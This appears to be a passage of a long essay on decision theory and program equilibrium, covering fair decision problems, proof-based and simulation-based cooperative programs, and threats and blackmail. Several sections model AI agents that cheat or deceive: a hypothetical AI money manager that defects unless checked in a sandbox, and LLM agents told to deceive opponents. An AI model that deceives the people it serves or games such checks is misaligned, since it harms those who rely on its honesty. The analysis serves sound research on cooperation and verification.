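A payoff can depend on the act an agent performs, on the choice it would make in the situation it faces, on its whole policy, or on the procedure that produces its choices. The table gives an example of each and lists the theories whose followers do best in it.

| What the payoff depends on | Example | Theories that do best |
|---|---|---|
| The act | A pawnbroker returns a woman's watch if she repays her loan | CDT, EDT, FDT and UDT |
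| The choice in the situation faced | Newcomb's problem with an opaque box | EDT, FDT and UDT |
| The whole policy | A colleague lends her $500 if he expects that she would repay it | FDT and UDT |
| The procedure | Omega pays agents for choosing in alphabetical order | None of these |

The pawnbroker doesn't have to forecast anything. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts a choice that the person will certainly face. The colleague forecasts a choice that the borrower may never face, because if he declines to lend the money, she has nothing to repay or keep. If he does lend it, she already has the $500 when she must decide, so repaying is no longer evidence of anything good, and evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends keeping the money, assuming she has no reputation to protect. Counterfactual mugging belongs in the same row.

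Each row covers every problem in the rows above it and some others. A payoff that depends only on the act can also be described as depending on the policy that leads to the act, but the reverse isn't true.

### An Omega that rewards alphabetical order

*Fair problem class* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives the example in the last row. An agent must choose X or Y. It receives $10 if it chooses X because X comes before Y in the alphabet, and nothing if it chooses X for any other reason, such as wanting the money.

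Suppose Omega runs this game and can read the code of the programs that play it. One program sorts the names of its options alphabetically and returns the first. Another looks up its answer in an enormous list that gives the alphabetically first option for every set of options the program could face. Omega pays the sorting program $10 and the lookup program nothing, even though they have the same policy and nobody could tell them apart by watching them choose.

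Choosing X is worth $10 with one procedure and $0 with another, so the policy has no single value for an agent to compare with the alternatives. An agent that chooses by calculating which option pays best will find that both options pay nothing to agents that choose this way.

The example is contrived, but people also care how others reach their decisions, as when they trust someone more for helping without stopping to calculate. In 2010, Dai described two puzzles with the same feature, and later republished them in *UDT2 and against UD+ASSA*. In one, Omega simulates the agent for 10^100 steps and fills Newcomb's opaque box only if the simulation has chosen one box by then. The real agent has 10^200 steps to think. It gets the million if it takes one box after a few thousand steps, but nothing if it takes one box after more than 10^100 steps.

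In Dai's other puzzle, an agent does better if it is hard to predict. Omega lets the agent take one of a million boxes. Omega has already used 10^100 steps, with any shortcuts it could find, to predict which box the agent will take, and has put $1 million in every box except the one it predicted. The agent has slightly more computing time than Omega had, but it can't see the prediction program. No box is inherently better than another. The agent needs to choose in a way that Omega couldn't predict in the time it had, and two agents that take the same box may differ in how predictable their choice was. An agent that could choose at random, in a way Omega couldn't foresee, would almost always win. Dai concluded that many properties of a computation besides its final output might affect the agent's environment.

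### Two predictors with the same output

In *Functional Side Effects*, Garrabrant argues for a similar conclusion about predictors. Programmers say that a function has a side effect if running it does something besides returning an output. Garrabrant first treats Omega, the predictor in Newcomb's problem, as a function that returns either 1,000,000 or 0, and suggests that it has the side effect of making the person take one box. If the person knew that Omega would return 1,000,000 without examining her, she would take both boxes.

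Garrabrant anticipates two objections. One is that the agent's beliefs about Omega, rather than the way Omega works, affect her choice. The other is that her choice depends only on what Omega would have returned if she had chosen differently, so a full table of Omega's inputs and outputs would still explain it.

A second example is meant to avoid both objections. Two predictors each simulate a person for an hour and then return 0. One tortures the simulated person, and the other tries to give her what she values. The real person presumably prefers that the second predictor run. The outputs can't explain her preference, because they are the same. Her beliefs can't explain it either, because she can prefer the second predictor even if she will never learn which one ran. Garrabrant concludes that describing a computation by its inputs and outputs is sometimes an oversimplification.

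One commenter replied that simulating someone is an output rather than a side effect, at least on some views about which observers count, and found it odd that a simulation inside a black hole, cut off from the rest of the world, should affect anyone's behaviour. Another objected that in programming, "side effect" means a change to the state of the program that called the function. Garrabrant conceded that the term was a poor choice.

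The first reply seems right for updateless decision theory (UDT). UDT assigns values to complete accounts of how the world's programs run, and a complete account includes an hour of torture inside a predictor. An agent that cares about the simulated person can therefore take the torture into account without any special category of side effects. But the argument still counts against describing a predictor only by the forecasts it returns. It also applies to the agent's own thinking. Suppose an agent predicts other people by running detailed simulations of them, and those simulations are conscious. Another agent might make all the same choices, and so have the same policy, without simulating anyone or causing any suffering.

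### Choosing which program to become

If the procedure matters, perhaps the agent should choose it. Garrabrant suggested something like this for the problem of the two numbered copies. Each copy would look for a way of computing its answer that also led the other copy to give a different answer. Dai replied that this was close to UDT2, a 2011 idea in which the agent chooses which program to become and when.

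Dai's motivating example is a prisoner's dilemma between two UDT agents, A and B. A must decide within 10^100 steps, and B has vastly more. While working out the consequences of its options, B is likely to simulate A and discover what A does. A's choice then looks settled to B, so B defects.

Dai thinks A should instead turn itself into a program called K. K simulates the original A and B, and cooperates if and only if both of them turn into K before a deadline. If B now simulates A, it finds that A has become K and can prove that K will defect unless B becomes K in time. B's best choice is to become K as well, and the two cooperate. B's extra computing power no longer does any harm, because what B discovers about A is a reason to cooperate.

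A UDT2 agent would interrupt its reasoning at regular intervals to estimate, for every program T, what would follow if it became T at that moment. It would then choose the program with the best expected results and run it on its input. One candidate program continues thinking and repeats the comparison later, so the agent also decides how long to think. Dai thought UDT2 could handle the problem of the agent that simulates its predictor and the two puzzles from 2010, but was not very happy with the theory by the time the posts were republished.

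According to a commenter on Garrabrant's post, Nesov answered immediately that UDT2 was a special case of the original theory. McAllister explains that whoever specifies a UDT agent has to list its possible outputs, and that "turn into program T at time t" can be one of them. The commenter added that there should then be a "UDT2.1", which would choose a whole mapping from inputs to outputs of this kind.

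Nesov's point seems correct, and it means that the boundary between procedure and output depends on which outputs are listed. In Dai's puzzle with the time limit, "take one box" is a single output that only sometimes earns the million. If the listed outputs include times, taking one box early and taking it late are different outputs, and the agent can see that the early one pays better.

An agent can choose only so much of its procedure in this way, because it must use some procedure to make the choice. It may be too slow to compare successor programs before Omega's deadline. It can become an alphabetical chooser an hour before Omega reads its code, but that won't help if Omega pays only programs that were originally written that way.

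### Which problems are fair tests?

Nobody thinks the alphabet problem is an argument for choosing alphabetically. Causal decision theorists likewise deny that Newcomb's problem is an argument for taking only one box, because they think it rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this complaint to the philosophers Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis, who held that such problems unfairly punish rational agents.

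The essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* answers that Omega's payout depends only on the decision it predicts. Someone who takes one box gets the million whether she chose it by calculation, habit or alphabetical order. She can therefore get the million by deciding to take one box, but no decision about X and Y earns her the reward for being an alphabetical chooser.

The essay also quotes a defence of two-boxing by the philosopher James Joyce. Rachel takes the extra $1,000 and doesn't get the million. She admits she wishes she were like Irene, who leaves the $1,000. But Joyce says Rachel is wishing for Irene's options, not approving of her choice. The essay replies that it makes sense to envy someone's genes, but a person who envies only someone's choice should make that choice herself.

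Rachel has a good answer to this. She envies Irene's million, but making Irene's choice now would not get her a million. One-boxers and two-boxers disagreed from the start about whether the million is more like a gene or more like a choice, so calling Newcomb's problem fair gives a two-boxer no new reason to change her mind.

The essay allows rewards and punishments only for decisions. Yudkowsky's later, wider definition counts a problem as fair if payoffs depend on agents' choices *and policies* but not directly on their algorithms. This includes counterfactual mugging, which depends on a choice the agent may never face and which UDT handles well. Demski sets a similar limit in *Coherent Care*, where a decision problem may depend on a decision procedure's answers about many situations but not on its source code.

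These definitions may favour the theories they are used to defend. If a payoff depends only on the policy f, it can be written as V(f). No agent can get more than the highest value of V, and an agent that ranks policies correctly gets exactly that. The claim that UDT does best on fair problems is therefore nearly true by definition. A causal decision theorist could define fair problems as those where the payoff depends only on the act a, and use V(a) in the same way to show that causal decision theory (CDT) can't be beaten.

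UDT's supporters can reply that their restriction is weaker than CDT's, because problems where the payoff depends on the act are a special case of problems where it depends on the policy. UDT matches CDT on those problems and also does well on others where CDT does badly. Supporters also have a reason not to extend the definition to payoffs that depend on the procedure, since anyone could then defeat a given theory by inventing a predictor that pays everybody except that theory's followers. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory, including functional decision theory (FDT), can do best in every such case.

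This is a reasonable defence of drawing the line at policies, but the line is hard to draw precisely. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a game that punishes anyone who takes the same action as a copy of Fiona, a follower of FDT. If the copy presses the left of two buttons, any player who presses the right one wins and any player who presses the left one loses, so the payoff seems to depend only on the act. But Fiona always loses, because her copy does whatever she does. Intuitively, the game is unfair to her, and her score should be compared with that of a CDT follower who has to act differently from a copy of himself. Yudkowsky and Soares do not know a principled way to substitute one copy for another like this in every problem.

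The line also excludes some problems that seem worth solving. In the discussion *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, the person who raised the question thought the problem was unfair because the predictor can foresee only agents with simple enough algorithms. Another contributor had defined three classes of fair problems for UDT, using game trees, programs that can consult an oracle about whether other programs ever halt, and formulas in provability logic. Agent Simulates Predictor fits none of these classes, and the contributor had found no suitable class of ordinary programs.

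A third contributor thought repeating the problem could make it fair. If the predictor is a logical inductor that has data on the agent facing the same problem many times, it will eventually learn the agent's policy, whatever the source code looks like. This is plausible for an agent with a long record, but it changes the problem, which originally gave the predictor no earlier choices to learn from.

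Dai asked why anyone would define fairness to exclude a problem that a better theory might solve, and suspected the motive was to justify not solving it. Dai argued that an agent with one theory for such problems and another for the rest could first work out which kind of problem it faced and then apply the right theory. That wouldn't satisfy an Omega that pays only for alphabetical reasoning, since classifying the problem already involves another kind of reasoning. It could also fail against a predictor with a deadline if the classifying took too long.

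Dai prefers to ask which theory makes the best trade-offs across the problems that agents can expect to face. By this test, the alphabet problem counts for little because hardly anyone will meet it. A commenter on *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* similarly observed that a theory of always jumping off the nearest cliff would win in a few narrow circumstances but not on average. Problems that reward quick or transparent reasoning might count for much more, since bargaining often involves them. Dai regarded the agent that simulates its predictor as a simplified case of bargaining. The test avoids having to define fairness, but applying it requires an estimate of how often each kind of problem arises, which none of the contributors offered.

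## Programs that read or run each other's code

In a *program game*, the rules determine how well a predictor knows an agent, which has been assumed so far. Each player submits a computer program, which receives the other program's source code as input and then chooses an action for its player. Because the whole decision procedure is visible, researchers can prove how particular procedures will fare against each other.

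The programs usually play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. If two people choose their actions directly, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and end up with 1.

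A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other player's stayed the same. A program fixes a whole policy because it determines a response to every program it might meet. Submitting a program is also a commitment, and it has ordinary causal effects because the other program reads it. Choosing a program by policy-level evaluation is therefore consistent with causal decision theory (CDT). The dispute over Newcomb's problem would arise again only if a player could still change her action after the other program had finished reading.

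### Cooperating with exact copies

The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. Preston McAfee described it in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, and Moshe Tennenholtz arrived at it again in the 2004 paper that introduced the term "program equilibrium". *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. Two players who both submit CliqueBot get 3 each. If one switches to any other program, the other's CliqueBot defects, and the switcher gets at most 1.

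Tennenholtz also proved a "folk theorem", game theorists' name for a result about which payoffs equilibria can produce. As stated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), the theorem is that a set of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions. First, the players must be able to produce the payoffs by some choice of actions, each randomising independently if necessary. Second, each player must get at least as much as she could secure if the others did their best to punish her, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the proof, each player submits a program that plays an agreed part if the others submitted the agreed programs and punishes them otherwise.

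This allows some very unequal arrangements. In an interview by Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld describes one player who always cooperates and another who cooperates 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the first averages 1.8 and the second 3.4. The first player accepts this because the alternative is 1. The second could reduce its cooperation to one time in three before the first would lose nothing by abandoning the arrangement. The theorem shows that mutual cooperation can be stable, but it gives no reason to expect that outcome over the unequal ones.

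A more practical weakness of CliqueBot is that it defects against programs that behave the same way but are written differently. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy's code makes the other copy defect, even though the comment doesn't affect how the code runs. An extra space has the same effect, as does writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" instead of "if the programs are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect". Two players who had the same idea but typed it differently get 1 each instead of 3. They can avoid this by agreeing on the exact text beforehand, but that is little help to people who write their programs years apart or have never met.

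CliqueBot rewards a particular piece of text, so another program with the same policy but different text gets nothing. In this respect it is like the Omega that pays only for choosing alphabetically. Looser tests of the text can be fooled. In an early tournament, as Oesterheld recalls it, many programs checked whether their opponent's code contained certain words, and the winning program contained those words but defected.

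### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. Their *FairBot* searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program cooperates with it. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise, it defects. If the axioms prove only truths, no program can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

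When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Vladimir Slepnev proved that they cooperate. His proof uses Löb's theorem, which also led a solitary agent to take $5 instead of $10. By this theorem, if the axioms prove "if S has a proof, S is true" for some sentence S, they also prove S. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the sentence "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

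1. If A has a proof, FairBot 2 will find it and cooperate, so B is true.
2. If B has a proof, FairBot 1 will find it and cooperate, so A is true.
3. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each.
4. Therefore, if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true. The axioms can establish this from the two programs' code.
5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "A and B".
6. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

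These steps don't require the two programs to have the same text. FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, and so do many that rely on somewhat different axioms.

The result depends on which sentence the programs try to prove. Suppose a program cooperates *unless* it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two such programs defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The proof follows the same six steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates". Filan compares the search to setting up a self-fulfilling prophecy, so it matters that the prophecy is a good one.

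*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved the previously open problem of what happens when FairBot meets this second program, for versions that search proofs up to the same length. FairBot looks for a proof that the other program cooperates, and the other program looks for a proof that FairBot defects. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns either program into the other, and turns any proof that the other program cooperates into an equally long proof that FairBot defects. So the searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate and the other program would defect, which would mean FairBot had proved something false. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects and gets 4, while the other program cooperates and gets 0.

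The limit on proof length matters because a program that searched every possible proof might never finish. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches, which implies that two FairBots still cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if those limits differ.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with *CooperateBot*, a program that cooperates with everybody, and so earns 3 where it could have had 4. Barasz and colleagues count this as a fault. A cold virus, they note, could mutate and make its host much sicker, and it does not, but nobody feels obliged to return the favour by going out and infecting friends. (Someone who cared about the other party's welfare would have different payoffs, and would perhaps not be in a Prisoner's Dilemma at all.)

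*PrudentBot* cooperates only if it finds proofs that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against *DefectBot*, which always defects. *CooperateBot* cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it.

The second proof needs an extra axiom, that the original axioms are consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because no proof exists that DefectBot cooperates. Inconsistent axioms would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, so showing that no such proof exists requires assuming consistency. The original axioms cannot prove their own consistency, so PrudentBot adds it as an assumption for its second search. Without it, PrudentBot could not verify that another PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, and the two would not cooperate.

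The table gives the row program's payoff against each opponent.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot checks how its opponent treats a third program. Barasz and colleagues proved that programs of this type need some such check to both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. A program that considers only proofs about how the opponent treats *it* cannot do both, because once it cooperates with FairBot, it can prove that either opponent will cooperate with it.

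PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against every opponent in the table, but no program does best against every possible opponent. For any program X, someone can write another that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. Restricting opponents to those that respond only to provable behaviour doesn't help much. Such an opponent might cooperate only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it would defect against PrudentBot, which sensibly defects against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues doubt that programs like that would arise naturally, but found no precise way to exclude them. The difficulty of defining a fair problem therefore remains even when all the terms have exact definitions.

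They also would not consider it straightforward to apply this work to people, who read each other far less reliably than FairBot reads code, or even to governments and companies. Applying it to programs can be difficult too. If the opponent is a large neural network, it may be infeasible to prove anything about what it will do, though one can still run it and see.

### Cooperating by simulation

The obvious program for this purpose runs the opponent's program on its own code and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end.

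Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) gives a simple way to keep two programs from simulating each other forever. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without running its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent and copies its action. When two such programs meet, each program in the chain of simulations has a chance ε of ending it. The chance that the chain goes beyond n steps is (1 − ε) to the power n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. If ε is 5%, the chain contains 20 programs on average. The last program cooperates and each earlier one copies the program it ran, so both original programs cooperate. Oesterheld likens the method to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

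The probability must not be too high, or defecting against the program becomes worthwhile. An opponent that always cooperates with it gets 3. One that always defects gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, so cooperating is at least as good if

3 ≥ 4ε + (1 − ε), which means ε ≤ 2/3

Any ε above 0 and up to 2/3 therefore gives a cooperative equilibrium. A smaller ε is safer but makes the program slower. Against DefectBot the program averages 1 − ε, slightly less than FairBot gets, because it sometimes cooperates without first checking its opponent.

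This program may well meet a FairBot submitted by another player. Oesterheld later proved that the two cooperate. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates, and the simulating program cooperates if FairBot does. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists. PrudentBot needs a small adjustment to cooperate with the simulating program, which cooperates with DefectBot a fraction ε of the time. The two cooperate if PrudentBot requires only a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ, where θ is no more than 1 − ε. CliqueBot still defects against all of these programs.

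### Which outcomes simulation can reach

With three players, the method may never finish running. A program that simulates both of its opponents with probability 1 − ε starts 2(1 − ε) new simulations on average, and so does each simulated program. If ε is less than a half, that average is more than one, so the number of simulations tends to grow.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by having the program first draw a number of imaginary earlier rounds from a list of random numbers. It then simulates all the players in each of those rounds, handing them the same list with some of the first entries removed. Every simulated program is thus in an earlier round than the program that ran it, and those in the first round act without simulating anyone. The effect is a repeated game that takes place inside the programs, in which they can punish any player who defected in an earlier round. (Each program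 must store the results it has already computed. If it does not, and ε is small, the expected running time is infinite even though the programs halt with probability 1.)

Programs that all draw on the same list of random numbers can reach essentially every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem, and some others that require coordinated randomising, but programs with private lists cannot. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone takes 14 and leaves the others nothing, but if two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does.

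Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, using its random numbers so that it makes the same choice in every imaginary round of a given simulation. Each of the other two programs then has a 1/4 chance of seeing only cooperation, independently of what the other sees. Both see a defection only 9/16 of the time, so they often fail to hire lawyers together. The first pirate averages at least 10.66 gold pieces however the other two respond to defections, compared with 10 for cooperating.

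No other simulation-based program could close the gap entirely, and exactly which outcomes are possible with private randomness is still an open question. The full range of outcomes, apart from borderline cases, is possible in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The Prisoner's Dilemma above is one such game, because cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3.

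### When simulation costs money

Running someone else's program may be expensive. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can pay to learn what the other will do. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in the bank and is considering an AI system from a company called Bobble to manage it. If the system cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which she and Bobble split. If it defects, Bobble takes the entire $150,000. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the system in a sandbox first and see what it does. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

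| | System cooperates | System defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice simulates, and trusts it only if it cooperates | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without the option to simulate, Alice walks away, because Bobble would probably cheat her. One might hope that simulation would make Bobble perfectly honest, but if it did, Alice would save her $7,000 and trust the system blindly, and then cheating would pay. In the cooperative equilibrium, both sides randomise:

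- Let d be the chance that the system defects. Blind trust is worth 25 − 125d to Alice and simulating is worth 25(1 − d) − 7. These are equal when d is 7%.
- Let t be the chance that Alice trusts blindly. Cooperating is worth 25 to Bobble and defecting is worth 150t. These are equal when t is 1/6, so Alice simulates the other 5/6 of the time.

Alice then gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000. The bad equilibrium still exists. If Bobble's system defects at least 72% of the time (by the same arithmetic), Alice walks away without paying for a check.

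Lowering the price of a simulation makes Bobble more honest but doesn't change how often Alice runs one to check on it. Her rate of checking has to make Bobble indifferent between honesty and cheating, and Bobble's gains don't depend on what the programmer charges. The chance that Bobble cheats equals the price divided by $100,000. At $1,000, Bobble cheats 1% of the time and Alice still checks five times in six. Above $20,000, checking is never worth the money.

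Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation makes both players better off in a broad class of games where the only obstacle to cooperation is that the simulator cannot trust the other player. Elsewhere it can harm either player or both. In one of their games, the column player does better with Left than with Right whatever the row player does:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
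| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the players choose Down and Left, which gives the row player 2 and the column player 1. If the row player always simulates the column player, and doing so doesn't reduce the row player's payoff, the column player can choose Right and rely on the row player to see this and choose Up. The column player then gets 2 and the row player 1, so the row player would be better off unable to simulate. Simulation leaves both players worse off in games where cooperation depends on the simulated player's privacy.

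Simulation also reveals less if the other program can randomise unpredictably. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) studies this case. In its trust game, if Alice trusts Bob's robot, they each get 20 when it cooperates, but she loses 100 and he gains 100 when it defects. If Alice can learn only the robot's probabilities, she will trust it as long as it defects no more than one time in six. Bob can set the defection rate just below that and average about 33, while Alice averages just above zero.

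### Seeing only part of the code

A real program may have little information about another, perhaps only that the same company made both or how the other behaved in a few tests. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability for each program it might face. They prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, the equilibria have the same outcomes as those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection, however much else the programs reveal about themselves. As with forecasts about the borrower, the observation can change the outcome only if it depends on how the agent would act.

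One set of simulations used a library of eight programs, including FairBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot. Programs met at random, and those that earned more than average became more common. When the code was fully visible, every simulated population ended up cooperating completely, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. When part of the information was hidden, populations cooperated less, with small exceptions at low levels of visibility.

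The outcomes of two pairings in the library depend on an unsolved problem about how long a proof must be to show that another proof search fails. If both outcomes are the opposite of those assumed, 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation instead of all of them. The choice of library could matter more, since eight hand-picked programs are a tiny sample of the programs people might write. The researchers repeated the test on three related libraries. Two gave full cooperation every time, and the third, which had ten programs, did so 97.5% of the time.

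### Language models as readers and writers of programs

Proving how two programs will act towards each other is laborious. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Duclaux and colleagues' proofs in about two months, and the proof checker Lean verified every theorem.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can read a program and predict what it will do, without a formal proof. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked each model whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, then ran the programs to check. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. It scored 88.0% after they removed the comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84.2% after they replaced every name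 in the code with a meaningless string, so the models seem to have followed the logic of the code and not just recognised famous strategies by name. Programs that act partly at random were harder to predict.

These 2025 models are well behind the current ones. Their question was also easier than FairBot's, because the opponent was fixed and simple. Predicting a program that is itself trying to predict the program reading it may be much harder. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) similarly proposes programs that respond to the inferred meaning of an opponent's code, so that they need no formal proofs.

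In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents running on the model Kimi-K2 write the programs themselves. Two agents each wrote a program to play ten rounds of a game, saw the results and the other's code, and wrote a new one, ten times over. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and one in which players collected coins on a grid and could take coins that belonged to their opponent. They told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

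Agents instructed to deceive gained something at the expense of cooperative agents, but did not substantially outscore their opponents. In a model of how a mixed population would evolve, plain payoff-maximisers took over completely in the coin game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive agents.

The agents' programs examined the opponent's code most in the first of the ten attempts, and much less afterward. The agents continued to adapt to each other between attempts, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's earlier moves. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about program equilibrium, because a program can reward cooperation over ten rounds without reading the opponent's code, whereas in a one-shot game it can respond only to that code.

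## Threats and exploitation of a known policy

FairBot does better when opponents can read its code, but CooperateBot does worse, because it cooperates with everybody and PrudentBot exploits this. Similarly, a colleague known to lend to anyone will soon attract borrowers who don't repay. Policy-level evaluation has to count this exploitation as well as the benefits of being trusted.

### Matching pennies

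Ann and Ben each put down a penny without seeing the other's. Ben wins $1 from Ann if the pennies match, and she wins $1 from him if they differ. If Ben knows that Ann always plays heads, he plays heads too and wins every time. A more complicated rule, such as following the digits of π, does no better if he can work it out.

Ann can protect herself by choosing at random. Suppose she plays heads with probability h, and Ben knows h but can't predict her individual choices. He then plays whichever side is more likely. If h is 0.7, Ann wins 30% of the time and loses 40 cents a round on average. If h is 0.5, knowing her policy doesn't help him, and she breaks even. But she has to keep her individual choices private. If Ben can forecast each one with accuracy p, she loses 2p − 1 dollars a round on average, which is 20 cents at 60% accuracy and a dollar at 100%.

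An agent whose policy is known can sometimes protect itself best by behaving the same way every time. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which Ann receives a high or a low card at random and may show it to Ben. Ben then states his honest probability p that the card is high, and Ann loses p² dollars. If her card is low, she can show it and lose nothing. But if Ben knows that she shows low cards, he can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever her card is high and 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Ben always says one half and she loses only 25 cents.

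### Death in Damascus

Death in Damascus shows what happens when an agent can't keep its random choices private. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) tells the story of a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him and explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. The paper turns this into a decision problem by giving Death an appointment book, written weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions. A person dies if and only if the book names the city where he will be.

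In the version that Bell and colleagues studied, the best policy was to choose each city half the time. This works if Death knows the traveller's probabilities but can't foresee the choice itself. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a Death who also foresees the choice, including the result of any coin the traveller tosses in her head. They value survival at $1,000,000 and put the cost of fleeing at $1,000. The table compares her average payoffs against the two kinds of Death.

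| Policy | Death knows only the probabilities | Death foresees the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $0 |
| Flee to Aleppo | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Choose each with equal probability | $499,500 | −$500 |

If Death foresees the choice, she will die whatever she does, so the best policy is to stay and save the $1,000. Evidential decision theory (EDT) agrees. Causal decision theory (CDT) gives no stable advice. If she expects to stay, she believes the book says Damascus, and since leaving can't change the book, CDT tells her to flee. Once she expects to flee, it tells her to stay. The philosopher James Joyce's solution is for her to revise her expectations until the two options look equally good. If q is her probability of staying, that happens when

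(1 − q) × $1,000,000 = q × $1,000,000 − $1,000

so q is 0.5005. Each option then looks worth $499,500, although she knows that she will die in either city.

In Arif Ahmed's variant, this discrepancy leads the agent to give up a chance of survival. A stranger offers her, for $1, a coin whose toss even Death can't foresee. Using it to choose a city would give her a 50% chance of survival, when otherwise she has none. But CDT values each city at $499,500, so it values buying the coin and tossing it at $499,499, and she declines. Causal decision theorists can reply that whichever city she chooses, she would have lived had she gone to the other, which may be true but is a poor reason to turn down the coin.

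If a predictor is sure to match an agent's choice, she should choose the option where being matched is least bad. *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives an example in which she can go to Mount Olympus as well as either of two cities. Meeting Death on Olympus is worth $500, because she gets to talk to the gods, while meeting him in either city is worth nothing. Climbing the mountain is therefore the best policy, but CDT rules it out because, wherever Death is, she would do better in either city than on Olympus.

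A full policy-level analysis must also consider why Death warned her. As Arbital's *Death in Damascus* points out, he can't warn everyone who is about to die, because some of them would escape. Suppose he warns only those who will die even if warned, and takes the others without warning. If she always flees to Aleppo when warned, she can die in accidents in either city, because he warns her of those in Aleppo but not those in Damascus. She does better to stay in Damascus. But if Death spares anyone whom a warning would save, the best response to a warning is to go somewhere very safe, such as next to a good hospital. This policy makes her less likely to receive a warning, though she will still die if she does.

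### Paying or refusing a blackmailer

A blackmailer who can forecast people's responses will threaten only those who would pay. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it were published. She has written a program that publishes it unless the victim pays $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she is confident that the victim will pay.

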